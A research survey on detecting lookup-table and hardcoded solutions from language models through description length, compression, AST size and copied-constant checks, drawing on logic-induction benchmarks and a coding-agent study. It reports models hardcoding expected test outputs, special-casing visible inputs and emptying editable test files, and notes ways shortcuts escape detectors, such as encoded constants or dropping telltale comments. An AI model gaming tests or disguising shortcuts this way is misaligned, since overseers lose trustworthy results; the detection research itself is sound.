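A character count is easy to compute and works on any output, but it also includes comments, long variable names and spacing. Token counts have the same problem and depend on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a language model reads. The added length can be large. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write short programs that print given sequences of numbers. Saved as plain text, the programs took 5.26 times as much space as the sequences. Compressed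 with gzip, they took 0.59 times as much, and even less in an encoding designed for the small programming language they were written in.

Counting the nodes of the parsed tree (AST size) removes the effect of names and spacing. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses this count to score logical formulas. Each task describes several small worlds of objects with properties and relations, and the model has to write one formula that picks out the labelled objects in all of them. Raw size would mix up hard tasks with padded answers, since 30 nodes is a lot for a concept that needs 8 but almost the minimum for one that needs 28. *INDUCTION* therefore compares each answer with the formula that generated the labels, and counts it as bloated if it has more than 25 extra nodes.

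Batzoglou points out that the generating formula may not be the shortest solution, so an answer can be smaller than this reference. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) uses the same kind of reference, but only after the search has chosen its formula, so the reference cannot influence the answer. Most programming tasks have no generating formula. A known correct program can be the reference instead, but two competent programmers may write solutions of quite different sizes.

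AST size can greatly underestimate description length, because a number or string usually counts as one node however long it is. A program can store ten thousand yes-or-no answers in a single string of 0s and 1s and look up the right position, yet its tree would have only a few nodes. Labels can be hidden in the digits of α in Sterkenburg's sine rule in the same way. A node count is safe only if it also includes the size of each constant's contents.

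### What ordinary compressors miss

Compression is fast. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that the best compression-based methods classified a news text in 0.08 to 1.22 milliseconds on one laptop thread. But compression's weaknesses are more noticeable on short texts, and most answers to puzzles and programming exercises are short.

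Yoran and colleagues measured gzip on six kinds of data. It compressed 128-byte pieces to 99% of their original size on average, and one kind of audio data grew to 125%. The average fell to 75% for 1,024-byte pieces and 65% for a whole megabyte. Short pieces compress poorly because a compressor needs some text before it can find repeats, and each file has a fixed overhead.

Overhead can take more bits than the content. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed description lengths for small add-ons that adapt a language model to judge whether text is safe. In one case, the add-on's weights took 64 bits, while the scale factors needed to decode them took 512. Sharing one scale factor across all layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80 without changing the number of weights. Both totals are valid upper bounds on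 the description length, but most of the 576 bits came from the file format.

Ordinary compressors find repeated strings but not arithmetic patterns. One sequence in Yoran and colleagues' paper has 74 numbers, each stored in one byte, for a total of 592 bits, and gzip cannot shorten it. A program in the paper's small language reproduces the sequence in 320 bits. Listing numbers takes more bits than generating them from a rule. One line of the program lists 22 irregular numbers in 181 bits, while another generates 22 evenly spaced numbers, from 110 to 173 in steps of 3, in 24 bits.

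The choice of compressor affects the result. According to Hurwitz and colleagues, gzip reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best program on a public benchmark reduces it to about 97, including the size of the program. Compressors also differ in how far back they can detect a repeat. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) gives limits of 32 kilobytes for gzip and 450 for bzip2, and none for a statistical compressor called PPMZ. If a program copies a test that appears more than 32 kilobytes earlier, gzip encodes the copy as new text.

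These differences also affect detection. *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) sorted malicious programs into families by how well they compressed together with known examples. When the known examples were smaller than 200 kilobytes, accuracy was 82.5% with lzma, 75.4% with bz2, 66.7% with PPMZ and 29.2% with zlib. A threshold set with one compressor therefore may not work with another.

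Another problem with the compression ratio is that it measures repetitiveness. Ten near-identical facts have a low ratio, but so does a genuine solution with many similar branches or a lot of boilerplate. A table of unrelated entries, such as random keys and checksums, has a high ratio. The ratio can therefore flag genuine solutions and miss lookup tables unless something else shows what the repeated text is.

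### Code length under a language model

A language model assigns a probability to each next token, and a method called arithmetic coding turns these probabilities into a compressed file. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so the code length of a text is

−Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it).

The probabilities already give the file's length, so the file doesn't need to be produced. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses this sum to compare language models, dividing it by the size of the original text to allow for different tokenizers.

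In the 74-number sequence, the first number, 152, had a probability of 0.00028 and took 11.8 bits, more than the 8 bits it takes uncompressed. By the end of the evenly spaced run, the model could partly predict the pattern, and 173 took 2.0 bits. The next number broke the pattern and took 11.0 bits. The last number completed a passage copied from earlier in the sequence and took 0.04 bits. The sum for all 74 numbers was 416 bits, fewer than gzip needs but more than the 320-bit program.

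This measure handles short texts better than gzip does. On the 128-byte pieces, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 59% of the original size, compared with 99% for gzip. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which would be three gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) argues for counting the model too, in which case the best model size depends on how much data there is to compress. A detector that only compares answers with each other can ignore the model's size, because it adds the same number of bits to each answer.

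The model's training data matters more for a detector. If a benchmark leaked into that data, as apparently happened with Qwen3-8B, the model will easily predict a table of the benchmark's answers and give it a short code. The model under training is an even worse choice, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of rewarded outputs. If lists earn reward, their code length under that model falls as it learns to produce them. A separate model that stays fixed during training avoids this second problem.

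An extra model pass also takes much longer than computing the other measures. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed several monitors for coding agents. Those that made an extra pass through an 8-billion-parameter model took 31 to 36 milliseconds per solution on a B200 graphics processor, while simple statistics on the finished files took about one millisecond on a single CPU thread.

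### Length given the tests

The conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. With y as the visible tests and x as the model's program, it measures how much the program contains that a reader could not get from the tests. Hurwitz and colleagues describe the usual approximation. Compress the tests T, then compress the tests followed by the program P, and subtract:

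C(TP) − C(T),

where C is the compressed size. This is how the list in the example above came to 17 bits and the rule to 340.

The drop from a program's ordinary compressed size is better evidence of a table than a low value alone, because very short programs also have low values. In the example, the labels save 397 of the list's 414 bits, or 96%, but only 73 of the rule's 413, or 18%. The saving also depends on what counts as visible. If the compressor has also processed two facts saying that train0 has a car and that this car is red, it can copy most of the rule's vocabulary from them. The rule then takes 185 bits, and the saving rises to 55%.

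Many studies use a related quantity, the normalized compression distance (NCD):

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Normalized compression distance (NCD) is close to 0 when one text is nearly a copy of the other and close to 1 when they have nothing in common. In the example, the distance from the labels is 0.04 for the list and 0.82 for the rule. But NCD works well here only because the labels and the answers compress to about the same size. If the tests' compressed size is ten times the program's, a program copied entirely from the tests has a distance of about 0.9, and an unrelated program about 1. Dividing the program's conditional length by its own compressed size would give roughly 0 and 1 instead.

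The choice of compressor matters even more for NCD, which depends on finding copies across two texts. The distance from a text to itself should be close to 0, but *Information Distance* (2012) reports values between 0.5 and 1 for DNA from animal cells with gzip, compared with 0.002 to 0.006 with PPMZ. A stronger compressor isn't always better. Hurwitz and colleagues warn that language models compress text well but give unpredictable results for NCD, probably because two texts joined end to end don't resemble anything in the models' training data.

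Given enough tests, a perfect compressor could find the general rule, which would remove the difference in description length between the list and the rule here too. Ordinary compressors separate copied answers from derived ones because they shorten repeated text but can't derive answers.

One can also skip compression and look for test data in the program directly. *TestJack* (2026), a procedure for auditing coding benchmarks, extracts the numbers and strings in a program's changes, intersects them with those in the tests, and has a reviewer judge each match. Constants such as 0, the empty string and standard error messages are usually harmless. Exact expected outputs and unexplained checksums are not. Jiang and colleagues automate a similar check with seven features:

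- the share of visible expected outputs that appear in the program as constants
- the share of visible inputs that do
- whether the program reads its input at all
- the number of statements that print a constant
- the number of comparisons with a constant
- the number of branches
- the program's length

In their data, text features like these were enough to detect most hardcoded solutions when the model couldn't edit the tests.

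Matching constants takes little compute and is easy to explain, but it works only if the constants appear in the same form in the program and the tests. It can miss a program that writes 17 as 0x11, stores its answers in encoded form, or opens the test file while it runs. Compression can also miss the first two. Matching can also flag correct programs. If a task says to print "NO" when there is no solution, the word will be in both the tests and every correct program.

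### What models wrote when asked for the shortest program

Yoran and colleagues' test gives some idea of how these measures behave on programs written by models. They gave each model sequences of up to 128 numbers and asked for the shortest Python program it could write to reproduce each one. The natural sequences came from audio, text or DNA, and the artificial ones were produced by random programs in their small language. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, failed to reproduce 78% of the natural sequences, and GPT-4o failed on about 40%. On the artificial sequences, where a rule always existed, Llama failed on 67% and GPT-4o on 55%. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer errors.

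The researchers read 25 correct programs for each model and type of data. On natural sequences, between 84% and 100% of these programs were tables that just repeated the input. One by Llama split the sequence into several lists and rejoined them. Another stored the number 250 in a variable, used it in a few places and listed everything else, which made the program longer than a plain list. On artificial sequences, only 20% of the correct programs repeated the input, and the rest used patterns in the data.

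So both models often listed the data even when instructed to be concise, though they received no reward for either choice. Listing may not have been a mistake on the natural data. Nobody knows the shortest program for a snippet of speech, or can show that none is much shorter than the listing, because complexity has no useful lower bounds.

The test also shows that a size threshold can wrongly flag programs that use real patterns. Suppose the rule is to flag any program that is larger, after gzip, than the gzipped data it prints, since it has apparently compressed the data no better than gzip. On natural data this would catch many tables, because the correct programs averaged between 1.3 and 3.2 times the size of the gzipped data. But on the artificial data, where four in five correct programs used real patterns, the average was still 1.65 for GPT-4o and 2.18 for Llama. Much of the excess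 was probably Python syntax, which makes up a large share of a program's size when the sequence has only about 76 numbers.

Yoran and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on up to a million pairs of sequences and programs in their small language. It reproduced 92.5% of the artificial sequences, and its correct programs averaged 0.56 times the size of the gzipped data. Part of this improvement over gzip came from using an encoding suited to the language to measure the programs. The model almost always failed on natural sequences.

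### Separating structure from listed data

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish structure from randomness, so a random string and an intricate program can have the same value. Several theoretical measures try to separate the two. One of them, sophistication, splits the description of a string x into a program p and data d, such that p prints x when given d. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, define the sophistication of x as the length of the shortest p that halts on every input and, together with d, is at most c bits longer than the shortest description of x.

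For 10,000 coin tosses, p can be a command to print d, so the sophistication is close to zero although the complexity is about 10,000 bits. A lookup table also has low sophistication and high complexity, because it consists of a short lookup routine and a large amount of data. But a simple rule has low sophistication too, since its p is short. The red-car rule differs from a list in the size of d, which is zero for the rule and grows with every entry for the list.

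Sophistication is uncomputable and unstable. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many strings, raising the tolerance c by only about log c bits lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. A detector therefore has no single number to estimate for such strings.

Limiting running time solves the first problem. If programs may run for only n steps, the length of the shortest one that prints x becomes computable. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) defines this bounded length and shows that it falls to the true complexity as n rises. Another option is to add the bits needed to write down the number of steps to the program's length, as the study that enumerates short programs does in one of its two weightings. A run of a million steps then adds about 20 bits or slightly more. This penalty can favour tables, because looking up an answer is fast and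 working it out may not be.

Finzi and colleagues combine both ideas in a measure they call epiplexity. It is the length of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among all models that run within a time limit. Whatever that model can't predict counts as random. A configuration file full of random keys has almost no epiplexity, while the code of a working algorithm has a lot. Training a neural network on the data and measuring the area between its loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate. This makes epiplexity practical for comparing whole datasets, but a single answer of a few hundred characters gives a network too little to learn from.

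## Among solutions that fit every known case, do shorter ones generalise better?

On logic puzzles with a known short rule, an answer about as long as the rule usually works on new cases, while a much longer one usually fails. But among answers that are all longer than the rule, the shorter ones do no better than the longer ones. The most direct evidence on the question, Batzoglou's INDUCTION benchmark and a follow-up study, supplies both findings.

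### Small worlds and a planted rule

In each INDUCTION problem, the model must find a single logical formula that picks out the labelled objects in several small worlds. The objects can have two properties, P and Q, and two relations to one another, R and S. In the main version, called full observation, the model receives all the facts. This version has 375 problems, each with four to ten worlds of five to twelve objects.

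A program labels the objects with a hidden formula, which serves as the reference for size. One of these planted formulas is

∀y (¬S(x,y) ∨ ∃z (S(y,z) ∧ Q(z))).

If S means "follows" on a social network, x gets a label when everyone x follows in turn follows somebody with property Q. The formula for this rule has 15 nodes. GPT-5.4 returned exactly this formula, while GPT-5.2 returned one with 70 nodes that also fitted every label. On another problem with a 15-node rule, GPT-5.2 returned a formula with 370 nodes. That formula split the worlds into types by their overall features and applied different conditions to each type.

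Such formulas are close to lookup tables. The formula language has no names for objects, so these tables have to identify their cases by description and would pass the renaming test. INDUCTION therefore shows whether formula size can reveal tables that the renaming test misses.

Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each problem, labelled them with the planted formula, and used them to test whether each answer that had fitted the original worlds had captured the rule.

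### Results on new worlds

GPT-5.4's fitting formulas labelled the new worlds exactly right 92.6% of the time when they were at most one node larger than the reference, compared with 24.8% when they were larger than that. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 88.7% and 15.9%. An earlier version of the paper reported the same comparison for eight models, with a gap in every one. The smallest gap was 30 points, for Google's Gemini 3.1, whose larger formulas still succeeded 53.3% of the time.

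Long formulas could do worse only because models write them on harder problems, so Batzoglou compared different models' answers to the same problem, leaving out exact copies of the planted formula. The compact answers succeeded on new worlds 86.9% of the time and the bloated ones 12.5%. In the earlier version, which had slightly different figures, the compact answer did better on 88% of the 42 problems that allowed the comparison and worse on 5%. Problem difficulty therefore explains little of the gap.

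Excluding exact copies of the planted formula matters because that formula also labels the new worlds, so a copy cannot fail on them. Some of the remaining compact answers may be logically equivalent to the planted formula, since Batzoglou did not check all formulas for equivalence. The result may therefore be less informative about short formulas in general than about whether a model found the rule, but the latter is what matters for a detector of lookup tables.

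Models differed widely in how often they wrote bloated formulas. More than half of GPT-5.2's fitting formulas were over 25 nodes larger than the reference. The share was about a quarter for GPT-5.4, a fifth for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for xAI's Grok 4. GPT-5.2 fitted 43.7% of the problems, but only 19.5% when formulas more than 25 nodes larger than the reference are excluded. The same exclusion lowers Grok 4's share only from 50.7% to 46.7%.

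A compact formula can also be wrong. On one easy problem with a 20-node planted rule, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 both found a 13-node formula that fitted all the known worlds. Their formula requires x to be related by S to some object, whereas the planted rule requires x to be related by R to a particular kind of object. The two formulas are not equivalent, so they would give different results in some possible world. Cases like this may explain why the success rate near the reference is about 90% rather than 100%.

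### When several short rules fit

The advantage of compact formulas nearly disappears in a second version of the task, called contrastive induction. The formula must match the labels exactly in seven or eight worlds and mislabel at least one object in each of two or three others. Compact formulas that met these conditions succeeded on new worlds only about 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. In comparisons on the same problem, compact formulas succeeded 6.4% of the time and bloated ones 1.7%. The compact formula did better on only 14% of the 102 problems.

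The difference comes from how the program picks the worlds. For full observation, it keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas and accepts a new world only if that world rules out at least one surviving rival. For contrastive induction, it is designed to leave two to four rivals that fit every world the answer has to match. The other worlds rule out some of these rivals, but many formulas outside this group can still pass. On one problem with an 18-node planted rule, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each found a different 8-node formula that met all the conditions, and neither formula is equivalent to the planted rule.

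A short answer is good evidence of the right rule only if the known cases have already ruled out the other short answers. INDUCTION's full-observation worlds are unusually good at ruling these out because a program chose the worlds for that purpose. A handful of unit tests, or a train puzzle with two trains, rules out far fewer.

### Size relative to the true rule

The follow-up, *Hypothesis Frontier* (August 2026), used 300 of the harder full-observation problems and a subset of 64 that were harder still. It gave models several attempts at each problem. After each attempt, a program tested the formula on every labelled object, tried to repair it, and showed the model the best formula so far and its remaining errors. The new worlds had no influence on this process.

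The table shows how the final formulas for the 64 hardest problems did on new worlds. It covers 223 formulas from six models that fit every known case, grouped first by their own size and then by their size relative to the reference. A formula counted as a success only if it was right on every new world.

| Size of the formula | Number of formulas | Right on every new world |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 nodes | 29 | 100% |
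| 16 to 25 nodes | 62 | 90.3% |
| 26 to 50 nodes | 24 | 8.3% |
| More than 50 nodes | 108 | 1.9% |
| No larger than the reference | 85 | 100% |
| 1 to 25 nodes larger | 23 | 8.7% |
| More than 25 nodes larger | 115 | 1.7% |

Every formula no larger than its reference generalised, and almost none of the others did. In the larger set of 300 problems, all formulas up to the reference size also generalised, but that analysis used answers from only one model, Grok 4.3, which fitted 87 of the problems.

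The table also shows that a detector could have done nearly as well here without the reference. A fixed limit of 25 nodes would have passed 91 formulas, six of which failed on new worlds, and flagged 132, four of which held up. Comparing each formula with its reference would have passed none that failed, and would also have flagged four that held up. The fixed limit works because the planted rules are all similar in size. The examples Batzoglou prints have 15 to 20 nodes. If some rules had 5 nodes and others 60, a limit of 25 would pass lookup tables for the simplest problems and flag genuine solutions to the hardest.

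In practice, nobody knows the size of the true rule, because finding the rule is the task. A fixed limit is a reasonable substitute only when a program generates all the tasks from rules of known length, as with the train puzzles.

Without a reference, a detector might pick the shorter of two fitting answers. *Hypothesis Frontier* tested this rule on pairs of formulas that the same model had written for the same problem. The shorter formula's accuracy on new worlds was 19.9 percentage points higher on the 300 problems and 7.3 points higher on the 64 hardest. But much of this advantage came from pairs in which the shorter formula was the planted one. When both formulas were larger than the reference, the shorter one did slightly worse, by 1.5 and 3.3 points respectively, though neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

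This seems to conflict with Batzoglou's first paper, in which success on new worlds fell steadily as formulas grew. But the first paper averaged across different problems and models, while the follow-up compares pairs of formulas from the same problem and model. Nearly all oversized formulas also fail, which leaves little room for a difference between two of them. A 60-node formula and a 300-node one have usually both missed the rule, and the shorter one is not much closer to it.

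### More feedback, more bloat

The extra attempts and error reports helped models fit the known worlds far more than they helped on new ones. The study compared this feedback with simply repeating the original prompt, up to the same maximum number of attempts. On the 64 hardest problems, feedback raised the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra fitted from 56.2% to 81.2%, but the share it got right on every new world rose only from 28.1% to 32.8%. With feedback, Grok 4.5 fitted more problems (51.6% compared with 37.5%) but got fewer right on every new world (18.8% compared with 25.0%). That drop is only four problems, so it could be chance.

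Formulas from Grok 4.5 that fit the known cases averaged 35 nodes without feedback and about 101 with it, even after a final round of shortening. Reinforcement training also relies on feedback from known cases, but it changes the model's weights, which this search did not. If the same pattern held in training, average answer size could rise with the reward while performance on new cases stayed the same.

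Neither of Batzoglou's studies trained a model to keep its answers short, so neither shows what that training would do. The follow-up came closest, because its search favoured the smaller of two fitting formulas when choosing which to show the model next. Many of the models' final formulas were still far larger than the rule.

### Does shortening a formula improve it?

If length itself caused the failures, shortening a formula should make it more reliable. *Hypothesis Frontier* tested this with a program that edited each final formula and kept an edit only if the result was simpler and gave the same answer for every object in the known worlds. The shorter formula did not have to be logically equivalent to the original, so it could give different answers in other worlds.

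The program shortened 461 of 1,330 fitting formulas for the 300 problems and 173 of 379 for the 64 hardest. The share of attempts that ended with a formula that was correct on every new world rose from 30.4% to 33.6% for the 300 problems and from 18.9% to 20.0% for the 64 hardest.

These percentages include attempts that never produced a fitting formula, and the program left most of the fitting formulas unchanged. It had a larger effect on the formulas it shortened. On the 300 problems, 114 of the 461 shortened formulas matched more of the new worlds than before, and 29 matched fewer. On the 64 hardest problems, 20 of the 173 shortened formulas matched more and 15 matched fewer, so shortening made little net difference.

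The hardest problems probably gained less because their formulas stayed so large. Average size fell by about a quarter, from 128 nodes to 98, which is still several times the size of the printed planted rules. A lookup table shortened by that much is still a lookup table, so in most cases shortening a bad solution did not repair it.

In a few cases, shortening a formula made it generalise better. In the most extreme case, a formula with 762 nodes and ten large branches was wrong on all five new worlds. The program reduced it to 16 nodes, and the short version was right on all five. The study presents this as an exceptional example, chosen to show what the method can do.

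Merging two branches that repeated the same condition cut another formula from 29 nodes to 17, and it was right on all the new worlds both before and after. A size detector might have flagged the longer version, even though it had captured the rule. Simplifying answers before measuring them would avoid some of these false alarms, but it would also remove part of the extra length that makes lookup tables detectable. For the 762-node formula, it would have removed nearly all of that extra length.

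### An older dispute

Long before language models, researchers argued over whether simpler hypotheses predict better. In inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, lookup tables are a familiar problem. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) uses east–west train puzzles to illustrate how overfitting produces very large programs, with extra clauses that cover individual examples. In the extreme case, each positive example gets its own clause, which makes the program trivial to construct but useless for prediction. The paper scores programs by minimum description length to avoid this.

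More recent work suggests that length alone is not the best criterion. Short programs are often general, but a list with one entry is short and covers only one case. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) also measures programs by message length, but it computes that length exactly and adds an explicit preference for more general programs. The method outperformed a leading approach based on minimum description length, especially when there were few examples or when positive and negative examples were unbalanced. According to the paper, the preference for generality helps the method learn from less data.

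Genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, has a similar problem called bloat. The 2022 survey *Simplification of genetic programs* describes bloat as excessive growth that does not improve a program's fitness. *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) found that smaller evolved programs tended to generalise better across a range of programming problems. It also used automatic simplification to improve generalisation, much as Batzoglou's follow-up did later.

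Experiments with decision trees, which classify cases through a series of questions, however, produced evidence against the idea that shorter solutions generalise better. In *Exploring the Decision Forest* (1994), Murphy and Pazzani constructed every tree that fitted the training data on several artificial problems and two real ones. On many of the problems, the smaller trees were on average less accurate than slightly larger ones. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996) added evidence against preferring the simplest tree.

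In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two claims, both called Occam's razor. The first is that when two models predict new data equally well, the simpler one is preferable because simplicity is useful in itself. The second is that when two models fit the training data equally well, the simpler one will probably predict new data better. Domingos accepted the first claim and rejected the second as a general principle. A detector based on description length relies on the second claim being true for the tasks it monitors.

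INDUCTION is consistent with Domingos and the decision-tree results. Murphy and Pazzani compared the smallest trees with slightly larger ones, and the size of the true rule was unknown for the real problems. In Batzoglou's experiments, a short rule always existed, and the failing formulas were often tens or hundreds of nodes larger. Size can be a good way to detect a huge list of special cases even if it is a poor way to choose between two compact answers.

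### A length penalty on rules that a model writes

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies minimum description length to rules written by language models. When a model failed a task that required software tools, a language model compared the failure with the correct solution and wrote an if–then rule to prevent similar mistakes. This produced 72 rules for the ToolHop benchmark and 151 for the BFCL benchmark. The system later adds relevant rules to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

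Many of the rules overlapped or were too specific, so the researchers reduced each set with a two-part code. The cost of the rules is α times their total length in symbols, where α sets the strength of the penalty. The cost of the data depends on how many of the n known failures the rules correct. If they correct k, it is

−[k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)].

Starting from the full set, the program deletes a rule or makes it more general whenever the change lowers the total cost.

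The formula for the data cost measures how predictable the outcomes are. With 100 failures, the cost is about 47 bits whether the rules correct 90 or 10, and it is zero if they correct none, because uniform failure is perfectly predictable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting nothing would minimise this cost, but reply that the search starts from rules that already perform well, so deleting a useful one raises it. That holds only if the rules correct more than half of the failures. Below half, deleting a useful rule lowers the data cost and also shortens the rule set.

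The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, on randomly chosen test questions.

| Rules in use | ToolHop | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| All the rules the model wrote | 27.6% | 54.8% |
| Rules merged by a language model | 27.5% | 52.1% |
| Rules reduced by description length | 31.1% | 56.6% |

The last method gave the best results and left 67 rules for ToolHop and 121 for BFCL. But the experiment does not isolate the benefit of the length penalty. The program that minimised description length could test which failures each set of rules corrected, while the language model that merged rules worked only from their text. Testing alone might account for the improvement. The paper reports no run of the same search with α set to zero, which would have checked this. The researchers also chose α by the accuracy it gave on the known failures, so the final rules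 are not simply those with the shortest description.

On questions involving tools the rules didn't cover, reducing the rules by description length raised scores by only about one percentage point over using all of them, from 42.1% to 43.1% on ToolHop and from 47.6% to 48.5% on BFCL. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations the paper gives for these scores.

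## How well do size and text features detect shortcuts in code and written reasoning?

In an October 2026 study of coding agents by Jiang and colleagues, the length of a model's output detected shortcuts on programming problems only slightly better than chance. Checking whether the program contained answers copied from its tests worked far better.

Size worked well on Batzoglou's logic problems, but programming problems rarely come with a short rule of known size to compare against.

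### Programs written with permission to cheat

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming competition problems. In each attempt, the model received the problem and a file of example tests, wrote a program, and could revise it up to twice after getting the test results. In some attempts, it could also edit the test file. The other 101,744 attempts are the relevant ones for lookup tables, because the tests were read-only and any shortcut had to be in the program itself.

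On its own, the model rarely cheated on read-only tests, so the researchers told it that a program could succeed by recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs, without a general algorithm. The model then took a shortcut in about a fifth of the read-only attempts.

GPT-5.4 labelled every read-only attempt. It classed 11,937 as hard-coded, meaning that the program prints the expected answers, and 8,850 as special-cased, meaning that the program has branches for the visible inputs and general code for everything else. Only the hard-coded programs are lookup-table solutions in the strict sense, because the special-cased ones also contain a general rule. An attempt counted as a shortcut even if it failed the tests. A human annotator, who used a language model to help read the code, agreed with the labels on 97% of a sample of 305 attempts.

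Jiang and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random shortcut above a random honest attempt. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They calculated the AUC separately for each problem and then averaged the results. Harder problems need longer programs, so comparing program lengths across problems would confuse difficulty with cheating.

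### What each detector could see

The table shows results on read-only tests for problems that were not in the detectors' training data. The second column of scores includes only attempts that passed the visible tests.

| What the detector uses | All attempts | Passing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to the test file | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Length of the model's last turn | 0.577 | 0.622 |
| Whether the visible tests pass | 0.742 | 0.500 |
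| Words and word pairs | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Test-file edits and seven program features | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| Seven program features alone | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-8B's verdict on whether the program takes a shortcut | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The first detector scores exactly 0.500 because its 15 features describe a read-only file, so they are the same for every attempt. The seven program features are the ones listed earlier, from copied constants to program length. Jiang and colleagues give one score for all seven, so we can't tell how much of the 0.978 comes from the copied constants.

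Most shortcuts passed the visible tests and most honest attempts failed them, so a detector could score 0.742 by labeling every passing program a shortcut. The program features and the word statistics do slightly better when only passing attempts are compared, which removes this clue, so they must be detecting something else.

Length detects shortcuts poorly in both columns. A score of 0.577 means that a shortcut is longer than an honest attempt at the same problem about 58% of the time. Length is a rough measure of program size, since it includes everything the model wrote in its last turn, even comments. A simpler explanation for the low score is that competition problems usually come with only a few examples, and a lookup table with so few entries need not be longer than a real solution.

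When the model could edit the tests, the score for length was 0.216, so shortcuts were usually shorter than honest attempts. A detector that flagged long outputs would have done worse than chance. Many of the shortcuts emptied the test file and included no program.

Seeing the tests also changes program length differently across models. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) compared programs that five models wrote with and without access to the tests. With access, Qwen2.5 and OpenCoder-8B wrote slightly shorter programs, GPT-5 nano wrote slightly longer ones, and Ministral-8B wrote much longer ones. The study did not separate honest solutions from shortcuts, but its results suggest that a length threshold set for one model may not work for another.

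### Thresholds and comments

A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly in use, because its user has to choose one threshold for all problems. Jiang and colleagues tested this on passing attempts. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest programs, the detector that combined test-file edits with program features caught 88% of shortcuts, the word statistics caught 94% and the prompted model caught 99%. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of honest programs, the combined detector caught 56%, the word statistics 90% and the prompted model 95%.

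The word statistics therefore did better at strict thresholds despite their slightly lower AUC. This may be partly because the model often labelled its own shortcuts. About 93% of the cheating programs on read-only tests had a comment naming the shortcut, and words such as "hardcoded" and "expected" were more common in these programs. Comments are easy to remove, and when the researchers used the word detector as a penalty in training, the remaining shortcuts were mostly free of them. Copied constants are harder to remove because the program must contain them to print the right answers, although it could store them in a disguised form.

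The comments may have helped the prompted model too. It received the problem, the tests and the finished program, and answered yes or no to whether the program took a shortcut. It scored 0.995, so a small language model can recognise these shortcuts by reading them, without training for the task. But it scored only 0.672 when the shortcuts were mostly edits to the tests.

### Copied constants as a rough conditional length

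Checking for copied constants is a crude version of measuring a program's description length given the tests. Suppose the visible tests expect the outputs 17, 902, 33 and 4,518. A program that prints these numbers from a table contains all four, so the share of visible outputs found in its code is 1. Given the tests, that table takes very few bits to describe. A program that actually computes the outputs would probably contain none of the four numbers, and its algorithm would take many bits to describe even given the tests.

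Unlike conditional description length, the share of outputs counts each output once, however long it is, so the number 17 counts as much as a string of 200 digits. It also ignores the rest of the program. A program containing only a lookup table and a long, correct algorithm with the same table added for speed would both have a share of 1, but conditional description length would be low for the first and high for the second.

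On problems with yes-or-no answers, the share of outputs is 1 for almost all honest programs as well as for tables, so the detector has to rely on its other features. Compression handles these answers better, because copying "YES" and "NO" from the tests shortens the compressed form of an honest program by only a few bits. However, ordinary compressors also save little by copying numbers of one or two digits.

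Jiang and colleagues measured neither the compressed size of a program nor its size given the tests, so their study cannot show whether conditional description length would work better than checking for copied constants. Their result is direct evidence for checking copied constants and only indirect evidence for conditional description length.

### When nobody invites the shortcut

All the scores above come from data in which the prompt invited the model to cheat. When the researchers removed the invitation and ran 4,000 more attempts with read-only tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of attempts to 0.9%, or 37 attempts on 10 problems. The 22% rate therefore applies when shortcuts are permitted, and is little guide to how often the model would take them in ordinary use.

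Alarms are also less reliable when shortcuts are rare. In the original read-only data, about 400 of every 1,000 passing programs were shortcuts. A detector that catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 1% of honest programs would raise 352 correct alarms and 6 false ones. Under the neutral prompt, only about 16 of every 1,000 passing programs were shortcuts, so the same detector would raise 14 correct alarms and 10 false ones.

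This calculation assumes the detector's error rates stay the same, which they may not. Jiang and colleagues took several detectors based on the model's internal states, set their thresholds to flag 1% of honest attempts in the original data, and ran them on the neutral attempts. The detectors flagged only 0.1% to 0.4% of the honest neutral attempts and caught 70% to 87% of the 37 shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues don't report these figures for program features or word statistics.

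The form of the shortcut also depends on what the model can do. Across all attempts with editable tests, GPT-5.4 found 13,216 cases of test tampering but only 81 of hard-coded outputs and 95 of special-casing. The seven program features scored 0.614 there because most of the shortcuts were no longer in the program. Removing the phrase "by any means necessary" from that prompt did not reduce cheating. The rate was 19.5%, compared with 16.3% in the original test data.

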